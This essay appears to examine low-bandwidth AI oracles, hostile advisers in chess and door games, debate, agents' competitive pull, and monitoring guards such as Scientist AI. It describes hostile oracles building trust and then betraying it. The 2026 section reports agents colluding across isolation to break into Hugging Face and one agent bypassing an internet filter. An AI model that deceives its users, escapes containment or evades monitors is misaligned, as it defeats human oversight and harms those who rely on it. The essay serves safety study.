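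A win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. The two equal players had Elo ratings (the standard measure of chess strength) of about 1500, which is typical of a club player. The helper's rating was 3190, far above any human's.

Without help, White scored 0.51 on average. One move from the helper raised this to 0.71, and two raised it to 0.82. By the usual Elo formula, a player without help would need to be rated about 150 points above the opponent to score 0.71, and about 260 points above to score 0.82.

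### How the helper picks its moment

On each of White's turns, the weak and strong versions both choose a move, and a program estimates White's expected score after each one. If the estimates are 0.45 for the weak move and 0.70 for the strong one, the gap is 0.25. The helper steps in when the gap reaches a threshold set before the game.

A gap of 0.25 doesn't always add 0.25 to the final score, because a weak player often wastes a good position. To measure the real gain, Keren used 50,000 games without help and 50,000 in which the strong version chose one move at a random point. He then searched for the best thresholds with a simulator that drew on these records instead of playing new games. With three helping moves, this gave almost the same result as a search that used real games, 0.835 against 0.838.

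With four helping moves, the best thresholds were about 0.15, 0.18, 0.20 and 0.25. They rise because the helper has fewer moves left each time it uses one. It can use the first on a medium-sized mistake, but it should save the last for a big one.

The table counts the bits in this help, assuming that White makes 40 moves in a game and has 30 legal options each time.

| Helping moves | Average score | Bits to name the moves | Bits including the timing |
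|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 10 | 19 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 15 | 28 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 20 | 36 |

Oddly, the fourth move adds more to the score than the third. The last two scores come from threshold rules, but Keren also developed rules that weigh using a move now against what it would probably gain later. The scores for one and two moves may come from a better rule than the last two, so the rows may not be strictly comparable.

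Human players would probably gain less. When Keren compared positions that gave White the same advantage, programs scored about 0.08 more than people, because people miscalculate and run short of time. He suggests subtracting 0.08, which would leave a person with about 0.63 after one helping move and 0.74 after two.

### What the timing is worth

Naming one of 30 moves takes about 5 bits, and so does naming one of 40 turns. To see how much the choice of turn matters, suppose White loses 0.25 on each of three serious mistakes in a game and 0.01 on each of the other 37 moves. If the helper corrects one of the serious mistakes, White gains 0.25. If it steps in on a random turn, White gains only 0.03 on average, although the helper's move is just as strong. These figures are invented, but Keren's thresholds follow the same logic. With four moves of advice to give, the helper ignores every mistake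 that loses less than 0.15.

The weaker player can't apply Keren's rule, because the rule depends on knowing what the stronger player would do. The weaker player could instead ask for help when it feels unsure. Suppose it feels unsure on eight turns, would make a serious mistake on two of them, and asks on one of the eight at random. Its average gain is 0.07, which is more than it would get by asking on a random turn but much less than 0.25.

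Players also make some of their worst mistakes when they feel sure. In one of Keren's examples, the 1500-rated program overlooked the danger that Black would line up two rooks on the edge of the board, so it would have had no reason to ask for help. Similarly, Haiku never asked Opus about the step it had got wrong in its algebra problem.

The player can recover the lost value by showing the oracle every move before playing it and asking, "Is this a serious mistake?" If the oracle may say yes only once per game, it can do so on any of 40 turns or never, which makes 41 possible replies, or about 5.4 bits. After the yes, it can name a better move with 5 more bits. The total is about the same as in Keren's experiment because the oracle is again choosing when to help.

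The oracle could also stop after saying yes and leave the player to find the better move. A human player who knows that something is wrong can spend twenty minutes instead of one on the position. Answering only yes halves the number of bits, but it helps only if the player can find the right move by thinking longer.

A hostile oracle can say no at the critical moment. The player could discover this by analysing the game with another strong program, but by then the game would be over.

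### An adviser that may want the player to lose

Keren's helper always tried to make White win. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy, Armstrong and colleagues, 2020) proposed studying advisers that might try to make the player lose. In the proposed game, a player gets an oracle that is much better at chess. The oracle is picked at random and is either friendly, trained to help the player win, or hostile, trained to make the player lose. The player knows the odds but not which kind of oracle they have.

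Miller and colleagues wanted to train four AI systems through self-play: the player, the opponent and the two oracles. The player and opponent should be equally strong without advice, so that any difference in results comes from the oracle. The opponent should train separately and never learn that oracles exist.

The oracles could send one suggested move, several, or moves with reasons. The player would choose its own move before hearing the advice, and could then only keep that move or switch to a suggested one. Researchers could therefore see when the advice changed the player's move, and how high the chance of a friendly oracle must be before the player starts taking advice. Miller and colleagues would be more worried if the player ignored all advice whenever that chance was below 40% than if it did so only below 20%.

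### N doors and one prize

Following an oracle that is probably hostile can still be the best choice. In an example from Miller and colleagues, one of N doors hides a prize, and a player may open one door. The player has no idea where the prize is, but the oracle knows and names a door.

If the oracle is friendly with probability *f* and a hostile oracle always names an empty door, a player who opens the named door wins with probability *f*. A player who picks one of the N doors at random wins with probability 1/N, so following the advice is better whenever *f* is greater than 1/N. With ten doors and a 20% chance that the oracle is friendly, following the advice raises the chance of winning from 10% to 20%. With 1,000 doors, it raises the chance from 0.1% to 20%.

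If *f* is below 1/N, the player does better by avoiding the named door. A hostile oracle that expected this would sometimes name the right door. With ten doors and a 5% chance of a friendly oracle, it would do so about 5% of the time. The named door would then have a one in ten chance of hiding the prize, the same as any other door, so the player would learn nothing from the advice.

The rule works because the player can't do worse than miss the prize and has no idea where it is. Chess players have skills of their own and a game to lose. Suppose a player expects to score 0.51 alone, 0.71 with friendly advice and 0.21 with hostile advice. Following the advice pays only if

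0.71f + 0.21(1 − f) > 0.51

which means that *f* must be above 60%.

In a nearly lost position, the expected scores are closer to those in the door example. If the player expects 0.05 alone, 0.25 with friendly advice and 0 with hostile advice, following the advice raises the expected score when *f* is above 20%. Miller and colleagues expected players to follow advice blindly in such positions and thought researchers would learn little from this. One solution they suggested was a version of Go in which players try to get the highest score they can, so they nearly always have more to lose.

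### When good advice earns trust

Miller and colleagues also describe a game in which a friendly oracle can prove that it is friendly. The player opens two doors, one after the other, and the oracle names a door each time. One door hides a large prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing.

Suppose there are ten doors, the prizes are worth $100 and $10, and the oracle is equally likely to be friendly or hostile. A friendly oracle names the $100 prize first. The player finds it, follows the second suggestion and wins $110. A hostile oracle names an empty door, so the player ignores its second suggestion, opens one of the other nine doors at random and wins about $12 on average. Overall the player averages about $61, compared with $22 for opening two doors at random.

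A hostile oracle could earn the player's trust by giving away the great prize, but then the player would have $100. At most, the oracle could use that trust to steer the player away from $10.

Now suppose one of the empty doors hides a trap that costs the player $1,000 if opened second. A hostile oracle gains by naming the great prize first, because giving away $100 wins the trust it needs to cost the player $1,000. Finding the great prize therefore no longer shows that the oracle is friendly. On average, a player who follows the second suggestion loses $495 on the second door, while a player who picks one of the remaining nine at random loses $110.

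Each suggestion takes only 3.3 bits in both games, but this doesn't protect the player from the trap, because the trap was on the answer list from the start. Like the hostile oracle that let Kelly's gambler get rich before it lied, this one can be honest until the stakes are high enough. A player can rely on an oracle's good record only if the oracle gave up at least as much to build that record as it could gain by betraying the player later.

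In chess, building trust is also risky for a hostile oracle, because if it recommends too many strong moves, the player may reach a position it can win without help. But the player will stop listening if the oracle recommends an obviously bad move, so the oracle has to find moves that look good to the player and turn out to be bad a few moves later.

A friendly oracle has the opposite difficulty, since the best moves can look strange. Miller and colleagues note that perfect play sometimes looks bizarre to people in chess endings that computers have solved completely. An oracle that can send only a move can't explain why a strange one works, so it may have to recommend a weaker move that the player will accept.

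### Trials with human advisers

Members of the forum LessWrong tried a similar game in 2023, with people as the advisers. *Deception Chess* describes the first game, in which a player called Alex had three much stronger advisers, one honest and two trying to make him lose. They discussed the moves with him for two and a half hours while he played against a chess program.

Alex won, although the organiser estimated his rating at 800 to 900 and the program's at 1200 to 1300. A player rated 400 points below an opponent would normally average about 0.09 points per game. But the program played badly, and a single game could easily have gone the other way.

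Alex also misjudged his advisers, putting a 70% probability on Aphyer, one of the liars, being the honest one. Aphyer had planned to build trust with almost entirely honest advice and betray Alex later, but the program collapsed before he could. Aphyer once invented a worry that Alex's queen might get trapped, to talk him out of what looked like the best move. Analysis after the game showed that the danger was real, so the lie may have saved Alex from losing.

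The honest adviser gained less trust. He had supported the move that would have endangered the queen. Later he recommended giving up a pawn to reach a simpler, winning position, but everyone was too suspicious to accept it. He wondered afterwards whether he should have avoided recommending moves that looked suspicious, even when he thought they were right.

Alex concentrated on judging the moves instead of the advisers. He found it much easier to tell whether a suggested move was good than to think of one himself, and he took agreement among all three advisers as a strong signal. A version in which each adviser only named a move could keep this advantage. The three advisers would send 15 bits in total, and Aphyer couldn't have invented a worry about the queen.

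In the second game, a beginner had advisers rated about 1900 on Chess.com, and he lost. The players were running out of time when one of the liars suggested capturing a rook in the corner. The honest adviser insisted that this was a terrible mistake, but the beginner took the rook at once. He said afterwards that he had been sure the honest adviser was lying. The advisers could hardly discuss anything more than two moves ahead with him, so the honest one had to rely on general principles, and the liars could do the same.

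The organiser ran no more games after these two. In another trial that month, a forum member played both an honest and a dishonest adviser and let readers question them about a position. One reader questioned both at length, decided with 75% confidence to trust the dishonest adviser, and played the move it recommended. By Stockfish's evaluation, this turned an advantage worth about two pawns into a disadvantage of the same size. Two other moves the reader had asked about would have kept the game level, so the reader would have done better to ignore the advice.

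These trials provide little evidence about oracles that can only name a move, because they involved few people and their advisers could write as much as they liked. Nobody in the trials was close to Stockfish's strength.

Miller and colleagues also suggested letting the friendly and hostile oracles debate in front of the player. Researchers have tested debate more thoroughly outside chess. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), non-expert judges with a single adviser, who might or might not be honest, became less accurate when skilled people replaced weak AI systems as the adviser. When two advisers argued against each other, more skilled advisers made the judges more accurate. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work on four kinds of game, in which debate did best at a given gap in skill between the weaker and stronger systems, but every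 method succeeded less often as the gap widened.

The judge matters too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a comparison in which debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

### Using the results outside chess

The rules of chess determine the list of possible answers, so nobody has to think of the 30 legal moves, and the best move is always among them. A research funder, by contrast, has to collect proposals and may never receive the best one.

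Chess also makes it easy to measure how much advice helps. Keren could compare 50,000 games in which the strong program had made one move with 50,000 in which it hadn't. A company can't rerun the same year many times to measure the effect of changing one decision.

Good timing is more likely to be valuable in other work too, at least where most decisions are routine and a few have serious consequences. Suppose engineers build a bridge over 250 working days and an oracle may raise one alarm. The oracle needs about 8 bits to choose which day to raise it, or not to raise it at all. It would have to follow every decision and predict how each would turn out, which is much harder than judging a chess position. The engineers would also have to find the mistake themselves, unless the oracle used a few more bits to point to it.

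The danger from hostile advice depends mostly on how well people can check it. Miller and colleagues imagine a player who chooses the inputs to a mathematical function and earns whatever comes out. If the player can easily calculate the output, a hostile oracle can only waste a little of their time. If the player can only estimate it, advice that looks good is probably much better than it looks when the oracle is helpful, and much worse when the oracle is hostile.

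Miller and colleagues also imagine a player who designs the cheapest bridge that will survive a simulated load. A hostile oracle would look for changes that seem to improve the bridge but introduce a hidden flaw. They warn that such a design could be dangerous if someone later thought it was sound and built it.

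## What few-bit designs give up against unrestricted AI

In Keren's chess experiment, four moves of advice per game raised a club-level program's average score from 0.51 to 0.91. A helper that chose all 40 moves would have won almost every game, so advice on a tenth of the moves achieved roughly four-fifths of the possible gain. In most other work, limiting an AI to a few bits gives up much more. A restricted design's competitiveness cost is the useful work people lose by choosing it over an unrestricted one.

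When Armstrong announced the 2019 contest, he wrote that the safety of his two oracle designs "comes at a price", because people can't ask whatever they like or clear up a misunderstanding in a long discussion. He still expected "a surprising amount of good work" from them, but didn't estimate how much.

### The oracle and the genie

The Arbital dialogue that ends with the theorem-proving machine starts with a broader objection. Bob compares Alice's question-answering AI with a genie, an AI that carries out commands in the physical world. A genie that could build microscopic machines might stop other AI systems from becoming superintelligent, at least for a while. An oracle could only advise people trying to do this themselves. Bob therefore asks how much safer, or easier to build, the oracle is.

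Suppose disaster is certain unless somebody prevents it. A team has a 10% chance of building a genie that works safely, and a safe genie would prevent the disaster 80% of the time, so trying to build the genie gives the team an 8% chance of preventing it. If a safe oracle would prevent the disaster only 4% of the time, the genie is the better choice even if the team is sure to build the oracle safely. The oracle is one-twentieth as useful, so it would have to be twenty times as likely to work safely to match the genie, but it can be at most ten times as likely because the genie already has a 10% chance.

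The answer changes if the world has a fair chance of surviving without either system. Suppose that chance is 30% and an unsafe genie would eliminate it. Building the genie now lowers the chance of survival from 30% to 8%, while a safe oracle that adds four points raises it to 34%. Bob's objection is therefore strongest for people who expect someone else to build a dangerous AI soon regardless of what they do.

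Bob also points out that an oracle that writes the code for a genie is as useful as the genie, but no easier to build safely. A low-bandwidth oracle can't write that code, so it avoids that danger but is also less useful.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) summarises Nick Bostrom's discussion of oracles in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Oracles are easy to box, and people can sometimes check their answers with little effort, or check a random sample with more. But an oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy, useless questions, or change the world to make it more predictable, and people can misuse an oracle that works perfectly. Short answers make manipulation harder but do little to prevent misuse, as Dai's remark about a police state showed.

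### Why tools lose to agents

Branwen's own argument concerns "tool AIs", which compute and report but leave every action to people. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route and the driver decides whether to take it. Branwen expects agents, which act on their own, to be more intelligent than tool AIs and to outcompete them in the market.

The market argument uses Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one step of a process can save no more than that step's share of the total time. If a human supervisor causes half the delay in a trading program's decisions, improving the program can at most double the speed of those decisions.

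Giving a human the final decision can also make the result worse. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. Branwen writes that choosing among the programs' suggestions once contributed a great deal to winning, but from about 2007, more and more victories came from a human opponent's mistakes, including slips of the mouse.

On intelligence, Branwen argues that a system learns more if it can choose what to study, how long to think and which experiment to run next. For example, a medical trial that can stop as soon as the result is clear often needs far fewer patients than one with a fixed size. He also gives a short proof that an agent can match any tool, because it can choose to only answer questions, and can do better wherever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to tell when acting doesn't help, and it compares only performance, not safety.

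This second argument is weaker against low-bandwidth oracles than against the tools Branwen had in mind. A boxed oracle can still choose which papers to read and which simulations to run. It can't collect new data from the world, so it falls behind an agent when the knowledge it needs isn't in existing papers. A system that actively makes these choices may also develop goals of its own, but Armstrong and O'Rorke's design already assumes the worst about the oracle's motives and relies on the answer list for safety.

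Armstrong's short post *Tools want to become agents* describes another way for a tool to become an agent. If people ask a tool for the best plan that uses their resources, the best plan may be to let the tool act, because it may be the most effective resource they have. A low-bandwidth oracle can recommend this only if somebody puts it on the list of options, but somebody probably will, because it may well be the quickest way to get the work done.

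### Half a million lines of code

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's AI model Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives the size of the original as 535,496 lines, not counting comments. The work took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once and one engineer watching over them. It would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so these figures come from an interested party.

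If the engineers had only a yes/no oracle, they would need many answers for each line of code. As a rough illustration, ten bits per line is enough to choose among about a thousand possible lines. At that rate, the whole program takes 5.4 million answers. At one answer a minute, that is about 89,000 hours, or 43 working years.

Sumner estimates that writing the code by hand takes about 0.7 minutes per line, while asking the oracle ten questions per line takes ten minutes. The engineers would therefore finish 14 times faster by writing the code themselves. Even one question per line would take 4.3 working years, compared with three by hand.

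They could have a simple program ask the questions, as the hospital manager did, but 5.4 million bits fill about 223 pages, far too many for anyone to approve in advance. A program that asks an oracle for each line and then runs the result also turns the oracle into an agent.

Tests would catch many bad answers, but not all. Bun's tests make about 1.4 million checks on one common operating system, and the new version passed them all before Sumner adopted it. Users and developers have since found 19 faults that the translation introduced. These faults were accidental, and a hostile system could have hidden worse ones that the tests would also miss.

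An oracle could have used 1.6 bits to help Sumner choose between keeping Zig under stricter rules, switching to C++ and switching to Rust. But he says his team would never have done the rewrite by hand, because it would have meant a year without fixing bugs or adding features. A correct answer of "Rust" would have been almost useless to them without agents to do the rewrite.

AI companies now depend on agents for much of their programming. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its products and systems in May. To produce all of that code themselves, its staff would have to write at least five times as much as they do now. Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (September 2026) that Claude's role has spread beyond writing code. These are the company's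 own measurements, and lines of code are a poor measure of value, but they suggest how much an AI company would lose by switching to yes/no answers.

### Where human work sets the ceiling

The loss is much smaller when a long piece of work follows each choice. Suppose a funder has ten possible year-long projects, exactly one of which will succeed. Trying them in random order takes 5.5 years on average. An oracle can name the right one with a 3.3-bit answer, which cuts the time to one year.

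The oracle doesn't have to be perfect. If it is right 80% of the time, the search takes two years on average, because a wrong answer wastes one year and leaves nine projects to try in random order, which takes five more years on average.

Even a perfect answer can't bring the time below one year, because people still have to do the project. An agent that finished each project in a month would beat the perfect oracle without knowing which project to choose:

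| Who chooses the order | Who does the work | Average time to success |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random) | People | 5.5 years |
| Perfect oracle | People | 1 year |
| Nobody (random) | Agent, one month per project | 5.5 months |
| Perfect oracle | Agent, one month per project | 1 month |

In this example, the agent comes out ahead if it works more than 5.5 times as fast as people. Sumner estimated that Claude did in 11 days what would take three engineers a year, about 33 times as fast. His project was unusually well suited to agents because it was a translation with a large set of tests already written.

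A funder with enough money could also start all ten projects at once and finish in a year without an oracle. The oracle's answer would then save nine years of a team's labour but would not produce the result any sooner.

Agents lose much of their advantage when the work consists mostly of waiting. In Yampolskiy's example of two candidate cures, a one-bit answer cuts the average time to a cure from 4.5 years to three. Suppose two of the three years needed for each candidate are spent following patients to see whether they recover. An agent that did everything else instantly would still need two years per candidate. If it chose blindly between them, it would take three years on average to find the cure, the same as with the one-bit oracle.

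Few-bit answers are therefore most competitive where each one guides months of work that nobody can speed up, such as running a long drug trial or building a bridge. In the example of ten projects, 3.3 bits guide a year of work, while in Bun's case ten bits guide less than a minute.

### Who would accept the cost

Companies have strong reasons to build agents instead. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who now works on AI safety, told Fortune (2026) that companies build them because "that's where they can make the fast buck", and called the pressure to automate work "irresistible". *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, an online companion to a book about the dangers of superintelligence, similarly explains that laboratories make AI systems more agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it. Branwen argues that people want to arrive without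 driving, rather than get good advice about a route.

A company that restricts its AI also bears the cost itself, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose agents would add $100 million a year to the company's profits, along with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year. But if the company is worth $10 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $10 million a year. On average, it gains $90 million a year by using agents, and everyone else loses about $990 million.

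A company that refused on principle to adopt agents could lose its customers to a rival that didn't refuse, and the danger would remain. Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. His example is the US drone programme, where the Air Force has struggled to find enough pilots to oversee its aircraft and the remaining human control shows signs of becoming a formality.

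Users who make few, high-stakes decisions give up much less. A town deciding whether to evacuate does not need an agent that can write half a million lines of code. A funder with one large grant to award each year would lose little by accepting a 4-bit answer. An AI laboratory might also accept being limited to few-bit answers from a single model that it has strong reasons to distrust, particularly if it would otherwise not use the model at all.

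### What the incidents of 2026 changed

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research organisation METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

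OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks. In September an agent in training bypassed a filter on its internet access, and OpenAI announced a wider pause that covered its most capable models' use of tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). The company also shelved a model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

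These events strengthen the case for restricted designs in one respect, because anyone who makes Bob's comparison now has better reason to doubt that agents will work safely. The pauses also show that a leading company will temporarily accept a large cost, even while its rivals keep working.

But OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, so it was delaying its agents rather than replacing them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and global cooperation. Companies could do all of that and keep building agents.

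The incidents also weaken Armstrong and O'Rorke's assumption that an oracle's box is perfect, because OpenAI's agents reached the outside world from environments that their developers had meant to seal. Those agents had tools, and an oracle that can only return four bits has far fewer ways out. But its developers would still have to build the box, and limiting its answers to a list protects nobody if the AI can get out by another route.

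### A veto over a stronger system

People could avoid much of the loss of competitiveness by letting an agent do the work and using short answers only to stop it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a system for this, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part generates theories that explain the available data. Another takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability that the answer is true. They compare Scientist AI with Armstrong's oracles.

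When Scientist AI guards an agent, it checks each action before the agent takes it:

1. It works out the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, such as "do not endanger patients".
2. It estimates the probability that the action would break the rule under at least one of them.
3. If the probability is above a threshold that people have set, it blocks the action.

A guard that approves or blocks each of an agent's actions sends the agent one bit per action. If such a guard had checked each of the 6,502 recorded changes in the Bun translation, it would have sent 6,502 bits, about as much as 813 characters of text. Writing the code through yes/no answers would have taken more than 800 times as many bits.

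Sumner used something similar. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each batch of work, with instructions to look for reasons the code was wrong. They saw the changes but not the reasoning of the copy that had written them. They caught faults that the compiler had accepted, including one that would have freed the same memory twice. But they were copies of the model they were checking, so they could miss the same faults it did, and they sent explanations instead of single bits.

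A guard's false alarms take up human time. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, one of which is harmful, and the guard blocks 99% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. It will usually stop the harmful action, along with about 100 harmless ones. If a person needs ten minutes to review each, that is almost 17 hours of work a day. Raising the guard's threshold for blocking would reduce false alarms but let more harmful actions through.

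Bengio and colleagues add that the guard must be at least as capable as the agent, or the agent may get around it. They also warn that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal and carrying out the answers, as the simple program would have done for Bun. They don't think technical measures alone can prevent this, and call for laws and treaties as well.

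A question that assumes something impossible has no correct probability, so the system could give any answer without making an error. The designers want the guard to reject such questions, along with those whose assumptions are extremely unlikely.

### The state of Scientist AI in 2026

In June 2025, Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero to build Scientist AI (Booth, 2025, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*). He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that LawZero's approach is to build honesty into AI to make it safe.

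Armstrong and O'Rorke's low-bandwidth oracle gets its safety from limiting what a possibly hostile system can say. Scientist AI can return an explanation with its estimate, so its safety depends instead on training that doesn't give it goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that such training is possible.

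In their design, a program labels most text before training as something that somebody claimed, so the system learns to explain the claim instead of accepting or imitating it. During training, the system improves only by explaining a fixed set of data, never from what happened after people acted on its answers. An AI rewarded for users' approval, by contrast, can learn to flatter them.

The safety argument is that serious harm would require many answers to err in the same direction. Suppose a disaster would happen only if the system underestimated the danger in 100 answers, and each answer was equally likely to err either way. The chance that all 100 would underestimate it is about 1 in 10^30. Real errors aren't independent coin tosses, but Bengio and colleagues argue that nothing in the training pushes them towards the dangerous pattern, so it should remain very rare.

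This argument covers only part of what a guard has to do. A single wrong approval can cause a disaster, and the argument explicitly leaves out honest mistakes that come from too little data or computing time. If nothing in the data suggests that a new chemical is poisonous, an honest guard will let an agent release it. The argument also leaves out deliberate misuse.

Bengio and colleagues specify what the labelling program must do but do not yet have a finished method for doing it, and their proof depends on assumptions about how training behaves. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes experiments to test those assumptions. It also claims that accuracy and safety reinforce each other. That claim covers only the predictor, and someone who uses the predictor in place of an agent still has to do the work the agent would have done.

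Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the podcast in April 2026, said critics doubt that the approach would be as technically solid in practice, and think it could arrive too late to matter because the most capable systems are improving so fast and cost so much to match. The second criticism is especially serious for a guard that must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. If a company with a new agent had to wait a year for a guard of equal ability, it would have to either delay the agent for a year or use a weaker guard.

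LawZero says it is also researching agentic extensions, and Bengio told Wiblin that the honest predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The 2026 safety argument doesn't cover such systems.
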